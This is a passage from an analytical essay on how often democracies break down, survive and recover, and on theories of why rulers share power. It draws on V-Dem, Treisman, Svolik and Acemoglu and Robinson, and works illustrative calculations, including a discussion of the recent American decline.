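That analysis dates from 2021, and V-Dem's more recent figures are worse. At the end of 2025, 44 countries were becoming more autocratic. Of these, 28 were democracies when the decline began, and 15 of the 28 had already broken down, according to Democracy Without Borders, an international campaign group. Some of these declines have lasted many years, so we cannot calculate a yearly rate from the 15 breakdowns.

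A breakdown isn't always permanent. Of the 18 countries that Nord and colleagues count as becoming more democratic, ten are recovering from a recent decline. If a democracy collapsed and returned three years later, a survival study would record it as a failure, though its parties and courts might have remained largely intact.

### Does wealth protect democracy?

Rich countries are more likely than poor ones to be democracies, either because dictatorships tend to democratise as they grow richer or because democracies survive better in rich countries, however they began. Przeworski and Limongi, in *Modernization* (1997), tested both explanations on 135 countries between 1950 and 1990 and concluded that wealth mainly helps democracies survive.

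One study found that no democracy had ever fallen in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975, when its income per head was $6,055 in 1985 prices, or about $18,000 today. In the study's data, 32 democracies spent a total of 736 years above that income without a breakdown. This is strong evidence that the risk was low, but it doesn't prove that the risk was zero. If the true risk were 0.4% a year, there would still be about a 1 in 20 chance of seeing no breakdowns in 736 years.

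Some democracies have since failed at incomes above Argentina's in 1975. Thailand was slightly above that level in 2006, when its army overthrew an elected government, and the army did the same in 2014. During the 2010s, elected leaders in Turkey and Hungary, both well above that level, tilted politics so far in their own favour that V-Dem stopped counting either country as a democracy. There is no income above which democracy is completely safe, and even the United States has declined sharply on V-Dem's indices.

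Higher income still seems to help democracies last. In Treisman's models, doubling a country's income was associated with a 20% to 35% lower risk of breakdown on the four measures in the table. For a democracy facing a 4% yearly risk, that reduction would raise the chance of surviving ten years from 66% to somewhere between 72% and 77%. Each extra percentage point of economic growth was also associated with a 6% to 8% lower risk.

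It's harder to say why democracies last longer in rich countries. When Treisman added measures of inequality, oil income and the state's administrative capacity, income no longer had a statistically significant effect. But capacity and income are so closely correlated (0.86) that the models cannot separate their effects well. Perhaps competent tax offices and courts protect democracy, and rich countries have more of them. Something in a country's distant past could also have made it both rich and democratic. The link between income and democracy tends to disappear when researchers compare each country only with itself over time.

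Treisman found that richer democracies were also safer in Latin America once Argentina and Uruguay were excluded. He was rerunning an analysis by Scott Mainwaring and Aníbal Pérez-Liñán, which covered 20 countries from 1945 to 2005 and had found no relationship between economic development and the survival of democracy. Argentina and Uruguay had five breakdowns between them, four of them military coups. Before each breakdown, the armed forces had favoured dictatorship and held radical views on policy, and moderate wealth was apparently not enough to protect democracy from them.

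### Secure, or just not failed yet?

Old democracies break down less often than new ones, but this doesn't prove that democracies grow safer with age. Suppose 50 new democracies each face a 10% yearly risk of breakdown, another 50 each face a 1% risk, and these risks never change. In the first year, the average risk is 5.5%. After 20 years, about six of the high-risk democracies and 41 of the low-risk ones remain, and the average risk among them is 2.2%. The average falls only because most of the high-risk democracies have broken down.

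In a 2008 article, the political scientist Milan Svolik tried to separate democracies that are secure from those that have merely not failed yet, by modelling new democracies as a mixture of the two. Economic development, the type of executive and the type of dictatorship that came before all affected whether a democracy became secure. Among democracies that had not become secure, only recessions affected when they fell. An insecure democracy may therefore look healthy for years because it has not yet been through a recession.

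In *Which Democracies Will Last?* (2014), Svolik looked for an age at which a democracy's risk of breakdown drops sharply and stays low. He found one for coups, at about 20 years. The yearly risk falls from about 1 in 33 in a new democracy to 1 in 200 in an established one (*The hunt for stable democracy*, 2014). He found no such drop for takeovers by elected leaders.

These figures imply that about 74% of new democracies would get through their first ten years without falling to a coup. Adding an assumed takeover risk of 1% a year would bring the total risk for a new democracy to about 4% a year, at which 66% would survive ten years, as in the earlier example. After 20 years the total would fall to 1.5% a year, two thirds of it from the risk of a takeover.

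Of the 90 democratic breakdowns that Svolik counted between 1789 and 2008, coups caused 55 and elected leaders caused 27. Coups were most likely in countries that had been military dictatorships. Military regimes are the autocracies most likely to be followed by democracy, but officers who hand over power may later take it back.

Takeovers were more common in countries rich in natural resources and in those with presidential constitutions. But Treisman found no statistically significant link between presidential systems and breakdown, even when he looked at takeovers separately. Lueders and Lust cite the role of presidential systems as one of several questions on which good studies of regime change contradict one another.

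Twenty years is an average from a statistical model and doesn't guarantee anything for a particular country. Mali's democracy was about 20 years old when soldiers overthrew it in 2012. Relatively few poor countries had kept a democracy that long by 2008, so the model is based on less evidence about them than about richer ones.

### Does it matter how democracy arrived?

Peaceful mass movements help to bring democracy about, and the democracies that follow them also seem to last longer. *The democratic dividend of nonviolent resistance* (Bayer, Bethke and Lambach, 2016) compared democracies whose transitions involved a nonviolent campaign with all others, including those that rulers had introduced from above, and found that the first group survived substantially longer.

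They used matching, which pairs each democracy that began with peaceful protest with a similar one that did not, and compares how long the two last. The main weakness is that the paired countries may differ in ways the researchers did not measure, which is also a problem for studies of whether protest brings democracy. Bethke and Pinckney (2019), in *Non-violent resistance and the quality of democracy*, warn that existing studies had addressed this only to a limited extent. Many of the democracies that began with peaceful protest also date from around 1989, when democracy had unusually strong international support.

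Bethke and Pinckney reduced the problem by matching similar countries and comparing how much each one changed, so fixed differences between countries mattered less. They too found an advantage for countries with nonviolent campaigns, this time in the quality of democracy. It came mostly from freer speech and more freedom to form parties and associations. The conduct of elections improved less.

The evidence on alternation in power is more mixed. A common test of whether a democracy has taken root is two peaceful turnovers of power after elections. Bethke (2017), in *Nonviolent Resistance and Peaceful Turnover of Power*, found that a nonviolent origin did not clearly help a country reach its first turnover, but made a second substantially more likely among countries that had reached the first. Those countries are not typical of new democracies, because a first turnover is itself hard to achieve.

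Lambach, Bayer and colleagues (2020), in *Nonviolent Resistance and Democratic Consolidation*, give three reasons why a peaceful origin might have such lasting effects. It removes the old rulers without putting one dominant group in their place, leaves citizens more willing and able to mobilise again, and keeps the army out of politics. They base this on statistics and case studies of six countries, with just two for each kind of transition.

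Their leading example is Benin, where strikes and demonstrations in 1989 forced the dictator Mathieu Kérékou to accept a national conference that wrote a new constitution. Only 27% of adults could read in 1992, and the country had a history of coups. Yet voters removed Kérékou in 1991 and brought him back in 1996, and he left office at the end of his second term in 2006. When he and later his successor seemed to be seeking a third term, people protested under the slogan "don't touch my constitution".

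In 2019, new election rules in Benin kept every opposition party off the ballot for parliament. Democracy had lasted 28 years in one of the world's poorest countries, far longer than its income would suggest, before an elected president undermined it. This fits Svolik's finding that the risk of a takeover doesn't fall as a democracy gets older.

Democracy can survive a violent beginning, as it has in Liberia. Two civil wars killed well over 100,000 people before a peace process, backed by a large UN force, led to elections in 2005. George Weah lost the presidency in 2023 and handed over power peacefully, the second peaceful transfer between rival parties since the wars ended.

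The length of a campaign may matter as well as its methods. In 2018 the sociologist Mohammad Ali Kadivar published a survival analysis of 112 young democracies in 80 countries. He found that those that emerged from longer unarmed mobilisation were more likely to last. A long struggle gives people time to build organisations, train leaders and form ties that can restrain the new government. Egypt's 2011 uprising removed Hosni Mubarak in 18 days, which left little time for any of this. But a movement can keep going for years only if it is fairly well organised to begin with and the government cannot or will not crush it. Those conditions might help democracy survive even if the length of the struggle had no effect of its own.

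In *How to Win Well*, Jonathan Pinckney (2021) examined 76 transitions that civil resistance started between 1945 and 2011. Countries were more democratic five years later if the old regime gave way through negotiation or an election. These routes give the opposition a share of power and some agreed rules, whereas a coup or a sudden collapse may leave the army in control. In Sudan, mass uprisings toppled dictators in the 1960s and in 1985, but dictatorship returned after a brief democratic period each time.

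Pinckney argued as early as 2018, in *When Civil Resistance Succeeds*, that movements should stay active after victory without sliding into factional conflict. Waging Nonviolence (2018), an online magazine about protest movements, warns that constant street confrontation can stop new institutions from forming, and that people tired of the disruption may accept a return to authoritarian rule.

Both arguments are plausible, but the evidence is observational and the samples are small. A movement strong enough to force a dictator into talks may also be strong enough to defend democracy afterwards. Violence and factional conflict might be symptoms of a transition that is already failing.

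### From democratisation to lasting democracy

Multiplying the earlier rates of democratisation by rates of survival gives the chance of lasting democracy. The following illustrative calculation does not come from any of the studies.

The rates of democratisation, 20% after coerced breakdowns and 75% after uncoerced ones, are rounded from the Geddes data. The coerced case uses Michael Miller's 50% survival rate for democracies that followed coups, which implies a 6.7% yearly risk that the democracy ends. The uncoerced case uses a yearly risk of 4%, which seems reasonable because Guo and Stradiotto's study of democratic transitions since 1900, as reported by Bethke and Pinckney, found that cooperative transitions led to longer-lived democracies.

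| Type of breakdown | Democracy follows | It survives ten years | Lasting democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coerced | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Uncoerced | 75% | 66% | 50% |

About half of the democracies that follow coerced breakdowns last ten years, compared with about two-thirds of those that follow uncoerced ones. If 60 of every 100 breakdowns were coerced, the share estimated earlier from the Geddes data, 42 would lead to democracy and about 26 of those democracies would last ten years.

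The survival rates are much less certain than the other inputs, but they matter less to the comparison. If new democracies had a 66% chance of surviving after either kind of breakdown, only 13% of coerced breakdowns would lead to lasting democracy, compared with 50% of uncoerced ones. Most of the gap comes from how often each kind of breakdown leads to democracy in the first place. The 75% figure for uncoerced breakdowns also makes that route look better than it is, because it largely describes elections that the opposition had already won.

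Both figures fall further if a democracy must survive 20 years to count as lasting. If the yearly risks stayed the same throughout, as Svolik's results suggest they might, about 5% of coerced breakdowns and 33% of uncoerced ones would be followed by lasting democracy.

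## What happens when power is seized inside a democracy?

Most of the evidence so far concerns what replaces an autocracy. But American companies are building much of the world's most advanced AI, so an abrupt shift of power caused by AI might well begin inside a democracy. The main questions then are whether the democracy survives and, if not, whether it returns.

### Coups, self-coups and slow dismantling

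Soldiers can overthrow an elected government in a coup. An elected leader can also suspend the rules all at once, as Saied did in Tunisia's self-coup, or remove the limits on executive power step by step. In Hungary after 2010, Viktor Orbán's government gradually weakened the checks on its power, interfered with elections and restricted the press. V-Dem stopped counting the country as a democracy in 2018.

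Treisman used three data sets to compare how democracies have ended. Two begin in the early 1800s, and the third, from Freedom House, begins in 1972.

| Data set | Coup | Takeover by an elected leader | Invasion or civil war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polity | 44% | 49% | 8% |
| Lexical Index | 51% | 39% | 10% |
| Freedom House | 23% | 76% | 1% |

The Freedom House figures differ partly because they leave out the earlier decades, when coups were more common. Treisman also counts a fall from "free" to "partly free" as a breakdown, which can be milder than the end of competitive elections.

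The table's "takeover" category includes both self-coups and the gradual dismantling of democracy, so it gives no separate rate for self-coups. Self-coups are also hard to distinguish from military coups. In Panama in 1951, the president dissolved parliament and suspended the constitution, and the army then removed him. Treisman counts this as a takeover because the president moved first. In Uruguay in 1973, the elected president dissolved Congress with the army's backing and stayed in office, but Treisman counts this as a military coup.

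A self-coup can also fail. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Within hours, lawmakers got inside and voted to end martial law.

Takeovers now outnumber coups, which Treisman attributes to the fall in coups since 1990. But his models are also consistent with a rise in takeovers. After adjusting for income, growth and other factors, he estimated that, depending on the data set, the risk of a coup was 51% to 72% lower after 1989 than before, and the risk of a takeover was 63% to 180% higher. None of these estimates is statistically distinguishable from no change, although the direction of change is the same in all three data sets.

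### Once a decline begins

V-Dem's researchers also study declines that have not yet ended a democracy. They look for yearly falls of more than 0.01 on the electoral democracy index, and record an episode of decline if the falls add up to more than 0.1. Using this approach, Vanessa Boese and colleagues found in 2021 that only about a fifth of democracies averted breakdown once a decline had begun. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) cites this result as a reason to worry about automation's effects on democracy.

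A January 2025 policy brief from V-Dem has a longer list, with 99 declines that began in democracies between 1900 and 2023. Fifteen were still unresolved, and only nine of the other 84 (11%) stopped short of breakdown. Eight of those nine were among the 49 resolved declines that began in 1994 or later, and one was among the 35 that began earlier.

These figures cover only serious declines, so they do not imply that a typical democracy has an 80% or 90% chance of failing. A country that loses 0.08 points and then recovers, for example, is not counted. The figures also include coups, which usually end a democracy at once and leave no time to prevent its collapse.

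Since 1994, 54% of democracies have had no such decline. If the other 46% had one each, and five in six of those declines ended in breakdown, about 38% of all democracies would have broken down over thirty years, or roughly 1.6% a year. That rate sounds much less alarming than 80%, but the two figures come from nearly the same data.

Democracies that were stable before they began to decline have broken down less often than those that had recently become more democratic. Nord and colleagues list 28 countries that were democracies when their decline began. Half of them had become more democratic only a few years earlier, and ten of those 14 have broken down. Of the 14 that had been stable, five have broken down, including Hungary, India, Mexico and Serbia. The United States is in the stable group. But V-Dem identified eight of the 13 surviving democracies as declining only in its last two reports,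 so some of them may still fail.

Treisman's method has the opposite bias. Kaufman (2025) points out that counting only outright breakdowns misses a much larger number of declines that stop short of collapse. Kaufman still agrees that the number of democracies that have collapsed is far from catastrophic.

### How often does democracy come back?

About half of the democracies that break down recover soon afterwards, though the exact rate depends on which cases are counted. The first two rows of this table come from *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024), an early version of an article published in 2025. The other two come from V-Dem's policy brief, which uses the 2025 article's data.

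| Cases counted | Share reversed |
|---|---|
| All declines since 1900, including those in autocracies | 48% |
| All declines in the last 30 years, including those in autocracies | 70% |
| Declines since 1900 that began in democracies (reversed after a breakdown) | 46% |
| Breakdowns of democracy since 1994 | 54% |

The 70% includes autocracies that became harsher and then relaxed again, so it is weak evidence of whether a lost democracy will return. The 54% is a better guide, but a recovery may not last. Zambia became a democracy again in 2022 and stopped qualifying as one in 2025.

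Some reversals are hardly recoveries. V-Dem's method recorded one in Tunisia because Saied held elections after his self-coup, although most parties boycotted them. Nord and colleagues call this a "technical" U-turn.

On average, successful recoveries halted the decline within about four years of its start and reversed it within about six. With the possible exception of Bolivia, no democracy in the data had returned to its old level after declining for more than a decade. V-Dem concludes that opponents need to act early, ideally within one electoral cycle. This is sensible advice, but the pattern does not prove that acting early saves a democracy. A decline may last ten years because the opposition was weak from the start.

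V-Dem's recovery rates combine coups and takeovers, so they don't show whether democracy returns faster after one or the other. Individual cases vary widely. Thailand had an elected government again less than two years after its 2006 coup, but the army staged another coup in 2014 and the country is still an autocracy. In the Gambia, a coup in 1994 ended one of Africa's longest-standing democracies, and the return to democracy began only with the 2016 election. Among takeovers, Mauritius stopped counting as a democracy in 2023 but was one again by 2025. Zambia took about nine years to recover. Serbia's democracy broke down in 2014 and had not returned by the end of 2025.

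Democracy might return more often after a coup, because foreign donors often press a junta to hold elections, whereas an elected leader who has dismantled democracy can point out that elections never stopped. But it might instead return more often after an elected leader's takeover, because that leader can still lose an election, as happened in Zambia and Mauritius.

According to V-Dem, independent courts, an honest electoral commission and a united opposition have helped countries recover from democratic decline. Legislatures have been able to do little once decline was under way, and attempts to remove the leader by irregular means have usually ended in democratic breakdown.

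### How safe is a rich, old democracy?

Treisman also used his models to estimate each country's yearly risk of breakdown, based largely on its wealth, growth and democratic history. Using data up to about 2018, he estimated a very low risk for the United States on every measure. The last column below assumes the yearly risk stays constant for ten years.

| Data set | Yearly risk | Ten-year risk |
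|---|---|---|
| Freedom House | 0.6% (about 1 in 170) | 5.8% |
| V-Dem | 0.07% (about 1 in 1,400) | 0.7% |
| Polity | 0.04% (1 in 2,500) | 0.4% |
| Lexical Index | 0.00002% (1 in 5 million) | 0.0002% |

On the Polity measure, Germany in 1932 was 115 times more likely to lose its democracy than the United States was in 2018, and Chile in 1972 was 234 times more likely. Chile's risk was still only 11%. The American economy would have had to shrink by about 62% in a year to raise the country's risk to that level.

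The models were fairly good at identifying which democracies were in danger. Treisman fitted them to data up to 2017 and used them to list the 20 electoral democracies most at risk. The list included four of the seven that V-Dem recorded as failing in 2019 and 2020. Predicting the number of failures was harder. A simpler model, based only on income and the state's administrative capacity, predicted 19 breakdowns on V-Dem's measure between 2000 and 2018, but there were 40. Its predictions were very close to the actual numbers on the other three measures.

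The figures for the United States are much harder to check, because no similar democracy has broken down. Leaving aside foreign occupation, no democracy in Treisman's data broke down with an income per head above about $26,000 or after more than 52 years of democracy. American income per head was about $55,000, and the country had been a democracy for 98 years even by V-Dem's count, which starts only in 1921.

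That record is reassuring, but it cannot support an estimate as precise as 1 in 2,500. Treisman's Polity model used 3,656 country-years. Even if none of them had contained a breakdown, that would have ruled out only risks above about 0.08% a year, which is twice his estimate. The rest of the precision comes from assuming that the pattern among poorer and younger democracies continues unchanged among richer and older ones. The highest of the four estimates is 30,000 times the lowest, and Treisman warns against taking the exact numbers too seriously.

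The historical record on income may also go out of date quickly. On every measure Treisman used, the richest democracy ever to break down did so between 2014 and 2018, though the richest case would tend to be recent anyway because countries grow richer over time.

Treisman left political polarisation out of the models because he could not find a reliable measure of it across enough countries and years. *The Crisis of American Democracy in Historical Context* lists polarisation as one of four known threats to democracy, along with conflict over who belongs to the political community, economic inequality and the expansion of executive power. It identifies five earlier periods in which many Americans feared for their democracy. Democracy survived some of them, but the disenfranchisement of Black Southerners after Reconstruction shows that a country can keep its national elections while millions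 of people lose the vote.

### The dispute over the United States

In its January 2025 brief, V-Dem listed the United States with Brazil and Poland as democracies that had recently stopped a decline before it led to breakdown. Jason Brownlee and Kenny Miao had earlier described the United States and Hungary as democracies that had survived backsliding, but Yascha Mounk objected in *The Danger Is Real* (2022) that it was too soon to say so.

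Nord and colleagues now date a new American decline from 2024. The country's score on the liberal democracy index fell by 24% in 2025, the largest one-year drop in American data going back to 1789, and its world rank fell from 20th to 51st. For the first time in more than fifty years, V-Dem classes the country as an electoral democracy rather than a liberal one, though it notes that the country could still belong in the higher category.

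The score for Congress's power to constrain the president fell most, from 0.86 to 0.61. Freedom of expression fell from 0.94 in 2023 to 0.73 in 2025. The score for the courts fell less, from 0.90 to 0.84. As evidence, Nord and colleagues cite the cancellation of spending that Congress had approved, the dismissal of inspectors general at 17 or more agencies, and legal and regulatory pressure on news organisations.

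By their estimate, a decline this large took more than four years under Orbán and about a decade under Narendra Modi in India and Recep Tayyip Erdoğan in Turkey. Only six one-year falls anywhere since 2000 have been larger. Five followed military coups, and the other followed Tunisia's self-coup.

Some scholars go further than V-Dem. Steven Levitsky, for example, has said that the United States now has some form of authoritarian government. This is a notable change of view, because *Global Challenges to Democracy* names him, along with Lucan Way and Treisman, among those whose work in 2022 and 2023 emphasised how resilient democracy is in affluent societies. However, it is one scholar's judgement, and V-Dem's ratings do not support it.

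Others question the ratings. V-Dem's scores depend heavily on expert judgement, and experts may become stricter over time, which would lower a country's score even if the country itself had not changed. Andrew Little and Anne Meng made this case in 2023 using more objective evidence, such as how often governments lose elections. Treisman (2024), in *Psychological Biases and Democratic Anxiety*, agreed that rulers around the world had not become better at entrenching themselves. Levitsky (2024), in *Resilience of Democracy's Third Wave*, accepted that the ratings are largely subjective but thought them mostly accurate. This exchange was about global trends and took place before 2025, so it doesn't settle whether V-Dem is right about the United States now. Experts' standards would have to change very suddenly to explain a fall of 24% in one year.

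The extent of the president's powers is also disputed. Supporters of the "unitary executive" theory hold that the Constitution gives the president sole control of the executive branch, so dismissing officials who resist is lawful. Nord and colleagues call this a fringe doctrine and see many of the dismissals as removing checks on the president. The courts have not consistently taken either side. The Supreme Court has allowed the president more control over federal spending but ruled against his tariffs, and four federal judges struck down orders aimed at law firms that had represented his opponents.

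Much of the disagreement comes from treating decline and breakdown as the same thing. V-Dem's ratings show that a rich, old democracy can decline quickly. But V-Dem still counts the United States as a democracy, so its ratings do not contradict Treisman's finding that no rich, old democracy has broken down. Treisman's estimates describe the country as it was around 2018, before the current decline. The risk of breakdown is probably higher now, since democracies in decline break down more often than others. It is probably also well below the 80% from Boese and colleagues, because most of the democracies behind that figure were poorer or younger.

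In *Trump’s Push for Executive Aggrandizement Puts Democratic Resilience to the Test*, an interview with the European Center for Populism Studies, Treisman treated the president's expansion of executive power as a test of democratic resilience and warned against assuming that erosion must end in autocracy. V-Dem's ratings don't yet cover all of that test, because its experts reassess elections only in years when they take place. The scores for 2025 therefore rely on the 2024 vote, which the experts judged free and fair. V-Dem's next report will be the first to count the November 2026 midterm elections.

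## Why would those who hold power agree to share it?

A ruler who allows free elections can lose power, income and sometimes liberty, and a ruler who controls the army and the police can usually refuse. Even so, King Frederick VII of Denmark accepted a constitutional monarchy in 1848, and South Africa's white minority government negotiated the end of its own rule in the early 1990s. Some scholars think rulers like these share power because the alternatives look worse. Others think most rulers never meant to share it and lost control by mistake.

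### The vote as a binding promise

The most influential explanation starts from a problem of trust. In *A Theory of Political Transitions*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) describe a country where a rich elite sets the taxes and a poor majority has no vote. The poor can revolt, but in normal years they would lose too much by doing so. In a recession they have less to lose, so revolt becomes a danger until the economy recovers.

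The elite could try to buy peace by handing over some of its income, but the poor know the payments will probably stop once the danger has passed. This is a commitment problem, because the elite will later have the power and the motive to break its promise. Giving the poor the vote makes the promise believable, because they will then set next year's taxes themselves. The elite can also resort to force, an option Acemoglu and Robinson developed in their 2006 book, *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*.

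Suppose an elite has an income of 100 a year. A revolt would cost it everything, repression would cost it 40, and democracy would cost it 30 in taxes. The people will accept a promised transfer instead of the vote only if the promise is worth at least 25 a year to them. Offering more than 30 wouldn't help, because higher taxes would damage the economy so much that the people would end up with less.

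If the people can threaten a revolt in 90% of years, they can expect the elite to pay in 90% of years. A promise of 30 is then worth 27 to them, and they accept it. The elite keeps 73 on average, compared with 70 under democracy and 60 under repression. If the people can threaten a revolt in only 30% of years, the same promise is worth 9, and they reject it. The elite then has to choose between repression and democracy, and it democratises because democracy leaves it with more.

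In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, a constant threat of revolt can make democracy less likely than an occasional one, because people who can always threaten revolt can make the elite keep its promises without having the vote. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), which awarded Acemoglu and Robinson a share of that year's economics prize, gives the example of Germany in the 1880s, where the government set up a basic welfare state without extending the vote. The example is imperfect because German men could already vote for a national parliament, although that parliament did not choose the government.

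The outcome also depends on how much the elite would lose by using force. If they lost only 20 through repression, they would keep 80, and they would choose it no matter how often the people could threaten a revolt.

The Academy works through a simplified version of the model that shows how much depends on trust. People can earn an amount A in the open economy or a smaller amount B in an informal one, where the elite can seize only a share θ of what they make. They expect the elite to take everything they earn in the open, so they work informally and keep (1 − θ)B. A revolution would leave them with μA, where μ is the share of the economy that survives the fighting. They therefore revolt if

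μA > (1 − θ)B.

In this model, rulers share power only because nobody can trust them to keep a bargain. Suppose the economy would produce 100 if it were open but produces 60 under the elite's rule, and the elite takes half. The people keep 30, so they will revolt if more than 30% of the open economy would survive a revolution. An elite facing that threat democratises because democracy leaves it better off than a revolution would. If the two sides could sign an enforceable contract, the people would instead work in the open economy and pay the elite part of the gain. That would leave the people better off than a revolution would and the elite better off than democracy would, so the elite would never democratise.

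The elite cannot fully trust voters' promises either, which may explain why some new democracies fall. Suppose the elite pays 30 a year in taxes under democracy and expects a coup to free it from them for three years, saving 90. Voters can cancel this year's tax to prevent a coup, but they cannot bind themselves for the following two years, so a coup would still save the elite 60. If a coup would cost the elite more than 90, democracy is safe. If it would cost between 60 and 90, cancelling this year's tax is enough to prevent it. If it would cost less than 60, the elite stages the coup, even though a binding deal for lower taxes would have left both sides better off.

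Acemoglu and Robinson argue that unequal countries are especially likely to move in and out of democracy. Inequality, they say, gives the poor more reason to revolt, and it also leads voters to choose higher taxes, which give the rich more reason to support a coup. They had in mind countries such as Argentina, which introduced universal male suffrage in 1912, lost democracy to coups in 1930, 1955 and 1976, and regained it in 1946, 1973 and 1983.

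### Do rulers really democratise for this reason?

Unrest seems to make reform more likely. Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen recorded 42 revolutionary events in Europe between 1820 and 1938, and found that governments were more likely to extend the vote after such events in other countries. Aidt and a colleague also found that riots brought on by changes in drought led to moves towards democracy in sub-Saharan Africa between 1990 and 2007.

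Britain's Great Reform Act of 1832 is more disputed. Aidt and Raphaël Franck compared 244 English constituencies and concluded that the Swing riots, a wave of rural unrest in 1830–31, led nearby voters to elect more reformers. Their main method was designed to isolate variation in the riots that was unrelated to local politics. Saiegh (2024), in *Reassessing the Link between Revolutionary Threats and Democratization*, points out that this method gave estimates two to five times as large as a plain comparison did, and attributes the gap to effects that were nonlinear and varied from place to place. The riots may therefore have mattered less than Aidt and Franck thought.

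A threat of revolt could also lead to democracy even if nobody worried about broken promises. Treisman (2020), in *Democracy by mistake*, tested the promise theory more directly. He used more than 2,000 sources to judge how well several explanations fitted each of 270 democratisations between 1800 and 2015. He repeated the count with eight definitions of democratisation, so his results are ranges.

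Popular mobilisation preceded 75% to 84% of the democratisations. But the promise theory also implies that the protesters wanted redistribution, that rulers gave them political rights in response, and that redistribution followed and the protesters went home. Only 4% to 6% of cases probably fitted the whole account. The clearest was South Africa in 1994, and others included Britain's 1884 reform and South Korea's transition in 1987–88. Poland's communist leaders had nearly the opposite motive, since they hoped that bringing in the opposition would win support for painful economic measures.

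Other researchers have found partial support. David Art studied 16 Western democratisations and found good evidence in only two that fear of revolution prompted rulers to extend the vote, and ambiguous evidence in three more. Stephan Haggard and Robert Kaufman found conflict over distribution in about half of the transitions since 1980, but did not check whether rulers were trying to make a promise believable.

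Few historical events will match every step of a simplified model, so the 4% to 6% figure probably understates the support for the general idea that rulers concede under threat. But it is strong evidence against the claim that most of them extended the vote to commit themselves to redistribution.

### Who fears for their property?

The political scientist Carles Boix argued in *Democracy and Redistribution* (2003) that elites accept democracy more easily when they have less reason to fear heavy taxes. Voters have less to gain by taxing the rich where incomes are fairly equal, and they keep taxes down where the rich could respond by moving their wealth abroad. Landowners and mine owners cannot move their property, so they have more reason to resist democracy.

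In the example of the elite with an income of 100, suppose the country is more unequal and democracy would cost the elite 50 in taxes. The elite would keep 50 under democracy and 60 by repression, so it would choose repression. Inequality can therefore give the rich more reason to refuse to share power, while also giving the poor more reason to demand a share.

Ben Ansell and David Samuels argue that the people with the most to fear from an autocrat are merchants, manufacturers and professionals who have grown rich without gaining political power, because the state can seize their property. These groups press for elections and a parliament to protect themselves from the ruler. Ansell and Samuels doubt that democracy is mainly about the poor taxing the rich. In England, property owners sought similar protection long before anyone proposed votes for the poor. As Sophia and Arslan recount, the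 barons who made King John accept Magna Carta in 1215 were rebelling against heavy taxes, arbitrary imprisonment and violations of their property rights.

Boix expects inequality to hinder democracy. Ansell and Samuels expect income inequality to help democracy if it reflects the rise of a new business class, but they think unequal land ownership hurts it by strengthening the old elite. Their own statistics support this distinction between income and land inequality.

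Studies disagree about whether inequality inhibits democratisation. Several conclude that it does and others find no relationship, which Lueders and Lust cite as a leading example of contradictory findings. Christian Houle found in 2009 that inequality had no clear effect on whether a country became a democracy but made existing democracies more likely to fail. Researchers have not agreed on an effect size, so inequality alone is a weak basis for a forecast.

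### Soldiers and stalemates

Rulers may also share power because they need people to fight for them. The sociologist Max Weber argued that European elites had to give ordinary men political rights once they had armed them. Italy extended the vote in 1912, while its conscripts were fighting in Libya. Before the First World War, British men could vote only if they had lived in one place for 12 months, a rule that would have denied the vote to many soldiers sent to the front. Parliament gave the vote to all men over 21 in 1918.

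Rulers seem to have rarely shared power to reward or motivate soldiers. Treisman found that 23% to 45% of democratisations happened during a war, civil war or serious threat, but at most 8% showed signs of this motive. War more often led to democracy by discrediting a government that lost or by letting the winners impose new institutions. The Soviet Union and Nazi Germany both raised enormous conscript armies without giving their soldiers any say in government.

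These figures test only whether rulers deliberately granted the vote in exchange for military service, not whether conscripts are less willing than other soldiers to defend a ruler against crowds. There is no reliable estimate of how much conscription by itself changes the chance of democracy.

A more common reason to share power is stalemate, as in El Salvador's civil war. Suppose two armed groups are competing for control of a country worth 100, and a war would destroy 40. If they are equally strong, each has an even chance of winning the remaining 60, so fighting is worth 30 to each. An election that each has an even chance of winning is worth 50 to each. But if one group has a 90% chance of winning the war, fighting is worth 54 to that group, so it has no reason to accept the election.

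Treisman found that 12% to 24% of democratisations involved a compromise of this general kind after a long and inconclusive struggle. This explanation had the most support of the five theories of deliberate democratisation he tested. The rivals were often political parties or social classes rather than armies. In Venezuela in 1958, for example, the main parties signed a pact to respect election results and share government posts. In Uruguay in 1984, politicians and the military negotiated the return of civilian rule.

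Formal pacts do not seem to be necessary, though. Geddes (1999) notes in *What Do We Know About Democratization After Twenty Years?* that most of the evidence for them came from Latin America and Europe, and that a study of 42 African countries found none. The claim that transitions always begin with a split among the rulers also generalizes poorly. It fits many Latin American juntas, but in much of Africa and eastern Europe the pressure came from outside the government.

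Geddes (2004), in *Authoritarian Breakdown*, explains rulers' willingness to give up power by what they can expect after they leave office. Most professional officers care more about keeping the army united than about governing. Some would rather rule and others would rather stay in barracks, but almost all want to do what the rest do, because a divided army can end up fighting itself. If a serious dispute divides a junta, its officers can return to barracks and keep their careers. By contrast, party officials and a dictator's friends usually lose everything when the regime falls, so they have good reason to stay united.

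This helps explain why military regimes give way to democracy more often than other autocracies do.

### Rulers who blunder

All these theories assume that rulers choose to share power. Treisman tested five theories of deliberate choice and found that 22% to 39% of democratisations fitted at least one of them. In 67% to 85% of cases, or about three quarters on average, the rulers had made at least one mistake that weakened their hold on power. The two groups overlap because a ruler may make a mistake and then negotiate.

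Treisman defines a mistake as a choice that gave the ruler worse prospects than another option available at the time. The most common mistake, in about 26% of cases, was alienating the army or security services. Mishandled elections and repression that provoked more opposition each contributed to about 22% of cases.

General Augusto Pinochet of Chile was so sure of winning a referendum on his rule in 1988 that his team made little effort to rig it. When he lost, he reportedly demanded emergency powers, but the other members of the junta refused. Louis-Philippe of France made the opposite error in 1848 by refusing to expand a very small electorate. His former prime minister, Adolphe Thiers, urged him to add 50,000 to 100,000 voters, but this would have cost him his majority, and he lost his throne after refusing. Francisco Franco of Spain chose Prince Juan Carlos to preserve the dictatorship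 after his death, and Juan Carlos helped to dismantle it.

Mistakes are easy to see in hindsight, so the reliability of these judgements matters. A research assistant coded 14 randomly chosen cases from the same sources without seeing Treisman's conclusions, and both classed 12 as democratisation by mistake. Half of the democratisations involved two or more mistakes, so rejecting one mistake would often leave the classification unchanged.

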